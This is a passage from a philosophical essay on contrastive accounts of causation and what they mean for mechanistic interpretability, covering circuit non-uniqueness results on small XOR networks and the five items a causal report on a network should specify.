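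Their strongest case against Schaffer is an assassin who puts 5 mg of poison in someone's coffee after considering 10 mg. Either dose would kill. If 10 mg is the only alternative under discussion, Schaffer's theory implies that a speaker could truly say the 5 mg was not a cause of the death, which hardly anyone would accept. This is a good objection to a theory of the word "cause", but not to the explicitly contrastive claim that using 5 mg rather than 10 mg made no difference to whether the victim died, which invariantists can also accept.

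Under invariantism, a causal claim could also be true in every conversation and still depend partly on human interests. Montminy and Russo let norms help determine which changes are relevant, so that the Queen's failure to water someone's flowers does not count as a cause of the flowers' death. They say these norms reflect general human interests, which do not vary between conversations.

### Claims that leave nothing for context to settle

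Bebb (2021) argues in *Demarcating Contextualism and Contrastivism* that contrasts can make causation objective. Bebb calls a relation natural if whether it holds depends on the world around the things it relates, and not on anyone's knowledge, aims or conversation. The claim that a lightning strike rather than no lightning strike caused a forest fire rather than no fire states both alternatives, so it has the same truth value in every conversation. Only shorter sentences, such as "the lightning caused the fire", need context to supply the alternatives. The four-place relation between cause, effect and their alternatives could therefore be natural.

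Bebb thinks this separates contrastivism from contextualism. Schaffer drew a similar distinction for knowledge in 2004, but by 2013 he was presenting his contrastive theory of causation as a kind of contextualism. Bebb considers this a mistake. Bebb's example of a contextualist about causation is Peter Menzies, who held that causal claims depend on what counts as the normal state of a system in a given context. Menzies called the idea that causation is a natural relation a philosopher's myth.

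Bebb goes further and argues that contextualism is incompatible with causation being a natural relation. One objection is that "I am six feet tall" is true for some speakers and false for others, although a person's height is a natural fact. Bebb replies that "I" refers to a person, whereas we use "caused" to say that a relation holds, so context would have to affect whether it holds. This reply is not fully convincing, because context could determine which relation "caused" expresses while the world determines whether that relation holds. In *Contextual causal dependence and causal contrastivism*, Céspedes and Baumann (2022) also defend a contextualism that they consider compatible with both two-place and contrastive causation.

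A researcher can use Bebb's main point without settling that dispute, provided that the contrasts give exact values, such as D at 0 rather than 2. The four places still do not specify how the rest of the network behaves, including any backup suppressor that takes over when K fails. Schaffer was open to adding contrasts for events other than the cause and the effect, which would cover this case.

Philosophers of neuroscience have used contrasts in a similar way. Carl Craver and David Kaplan hold that a complete description of a mechanism includes all and only the factors relevant to why a phenomenon P occurs rather than a specified alternative P′. For example, blocking a nerve cell's sodium channels can stop it from firing, so those channels help explain why the cell fired rather than stayed silent. Blocking certain potassium channels makes each impulse last longer, so those channels help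 explain why the impulse was brief rather than prolonged. The choice of contrast determines which channels belong in the explanation, but it doesn't change what the channels do.

Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare the search for mechanisms in networks to this kind of neuroscience. They count X as a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. Whether such an intervention exists is an objective matter. But this definition does not specify which intervention, so we can use it to establish that D affects the apology's logit without learning whether D explains a particular answer.

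### Whether networks contain explanations to extract

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a strong form of objectivity. They argue that a trained network contains implicit explanations of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Their "ur-explanation" is the idealised explanation of the network's behaviour on some range of inputs, in terms of the structures it has learned. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer match the network's activations. Predicting the right outputs is not enough, because a different algorithm could produce the same outputs.

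They also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it. Someone who wants to steer a model may need less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Researchers also bring their own theories. Those who break activations into sparse features have already assumed that the network represents concepts as directions and that only a few are active at once.

These two positions are compatible if the network contains the material for many explanations and researchers select from it according to their purpose. The small network's equations are the same whether the foil is "tennis" or an apology, and together they answer both questions. The extraction view therefore holds in this form, but not if it means that one set of components is *the* explanation of "basketball" for every foil. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do say that the ur-explanation is unique, although the cross-reference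 to their argument is broken in the published paper.

Their definition of faithfulness is itself relative to a range of inputs. If that range contains only chat questions about famous people with known sports, an account in which D is always 0 matches every activation, but it fails once the range includes an unknown name.

Matching activations can also leave two rival accounts standing. Suppose that the data contains familiar names with their facts and unknown names without facts, all in chat format. K and F then always have the same value, so these two formulas give the same D on every prompt:

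D = max(0, 2H − 3K)  D = max(0, 2H − 3F)

The first formula is the network's real equation. The second would mean that a retrieved fact, not a familiar name, prevents the apology. When the name is familiar but the fact is missing, the second formula predicts an apology, but the network guesses a sport. A researcher can decide between the two formulas by testing that prompt or by changing K and F separately.

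### One question with several answers

The explanations that cite F and K have different foils, so they answer different questions, and both are true. The two formulas for D, however, are rival answers to the same question. More evidence decides between them, but in other cases researchers have found rival explanations that pass every test they set.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria in interpretability pick out a unique explanation of a fixed behaviour. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit. They then tried two common strategies.

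The first strategy starts with the circuit. It removes everything outside each candidate circuit and keeps the circuits that still compute XOR perfectly, which left 85. It then searches for ways to interpret the units in these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that are consistent with the activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

A single unit can have several interpretations because its activation usually takes more than two values. Suppose a unit adds the binary inputs A and B, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. The unit is an OR gate if a researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "true", and an AND gate if she counts only 2.

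The second strategy starts with an algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two that compute XOR by different steps:

- Check whether at least one input is 1 and whether the inputs are not both 1, then require both conditions.
- Check whether only A is 1 and whether only B is 1, then accept either condition.

They looked for groups of units that could correspond to each intermediate step. To test a match, they changed a step in the algorithm, made the equivalent change in the network, and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

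Further experiments varied the size of the hidden layers in networks that computed one logic gate.

| Strategy | Median number of explanations, 2 units per layer | Median number, 5 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one interpretation under the circuit-first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the algorithm-first strategy. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

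Stating the contrast does not remove this kind of plurality. XOR has only two outputs, so the foil was already fixed. The researchers also held constant the behaviour they wanted to explain and what they did to the units outside the circuit.

But the totals probably exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count as different even if they differ by only one connection, and many of the explanations can be true together. If one circuit is enough to compute XOR, another can be enough too, just as either of two suppressors can silence D. These results conflict only if someone claims to have found the only circuit. Similarly, "OR" and "AND" can both be accurate but incomplete descriptions of a unit that adds its inputs.

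The two algorithms are a harder case. A researcher who had tested only one of them would have got perfect results and might reasonably have concluded that the network worked that way. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring simpler explanations still left more than one. They suggest stricter tests that account for all of the network's states and give a causal reason for leaving anything out. They also consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it allows people to predict and control the network.

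It is unclear how far these findings apply to language models, which are much larger and learn many tasks. But in the small networks, each intervention on a given input had one result. Multiple explanations arose only when the researchers summarised many results as a circuit or an algorithm.

### What an intervention supports

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should match their claims to their evidence. They take Judea Pearl's division of causal questions into association, intervention and counterfactuals, and apply it to a model's refusals.

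| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| An activation predicts whether the model refuses | Someone can read the refusal from that layer | That the layer produces the refusal |
| Changing the activation changes how often the model refuses | Intervening there affects refusals under the tested conditions | That this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new ways of evading refusals |
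| A certain change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | That change would have caused a refusal on that run | That it would do so for other prompts |

Joshi and colleagues point out that even when patching one component shifts the output, patching another might have had the same effect. Similarly, if adding a direction to a model's activations makes the model more polite, the direction can be used to control politeness, but the model may not normally use it to represent politeness.

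A researcher can test a counterfactual claim about one unit and one replacement value by running the same prompt again with only that unit changed. For such claims, the view that counterfactual claims about a single prompt are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision seems too strong. It is more plausible for claims about a concept such as honesty, because the researcher then has to know which activations represent the concept and how to change it without changing anything else.

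In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of about half could suggest a stronger conclusion than the method supported. They classified the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors may use loosely, so the result shows ambiguous wording more than error.

Joshi and colleagues also discuss how the available tests limit what anyone can discover. Two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. They call explanations that the available tests cannot separate an equivalence class. The two formulas for D belong to one such class until someone tests a familiar name without the fact. The tests determine which explanations can be ruled out, but they don't change the network's equation for D.

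### What a report has to state

A report has to specify five things for another researcher to check a causal claim about a network. The table specifies them for the claim that the familiar name caused the small network to answer "basketball" rather than apologise. The last column gives, for each item, a change that would make K's effect disappear or leave the answer at "basketball".

| Item | In this claim | A change that alters the result |
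|---|---|---|
| Fact | The output is "basketball" | Explain only the logit for "basketball", which stays at 3 |
| Foil | An apology | Use "tennis", over which "basketball" keeps its lead of 2 |
| Baseline | K is 0 instead of 1 | Set K to 0.5, which raises the apology's logit only to 1 |
| Held fixed | H and F stay at 1, and D is free to respond | Hold D at 0, which blocks K's effect |
| Range of prompts | Chat questions about familiar names with known sports | Include prompts outside the chat format, where K has no effect on the output |

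The shorter claim "familiar names suppress apologies" leaves all of this unspecified. Someone who tested it outside the chat format, or with D held at 0, would find no effect and might think the original result was wrong. If the claim stated the five items, she could see that she had tested a different one. If she then repeated the original test and K still had no effect, that would be evidence against the original claim.
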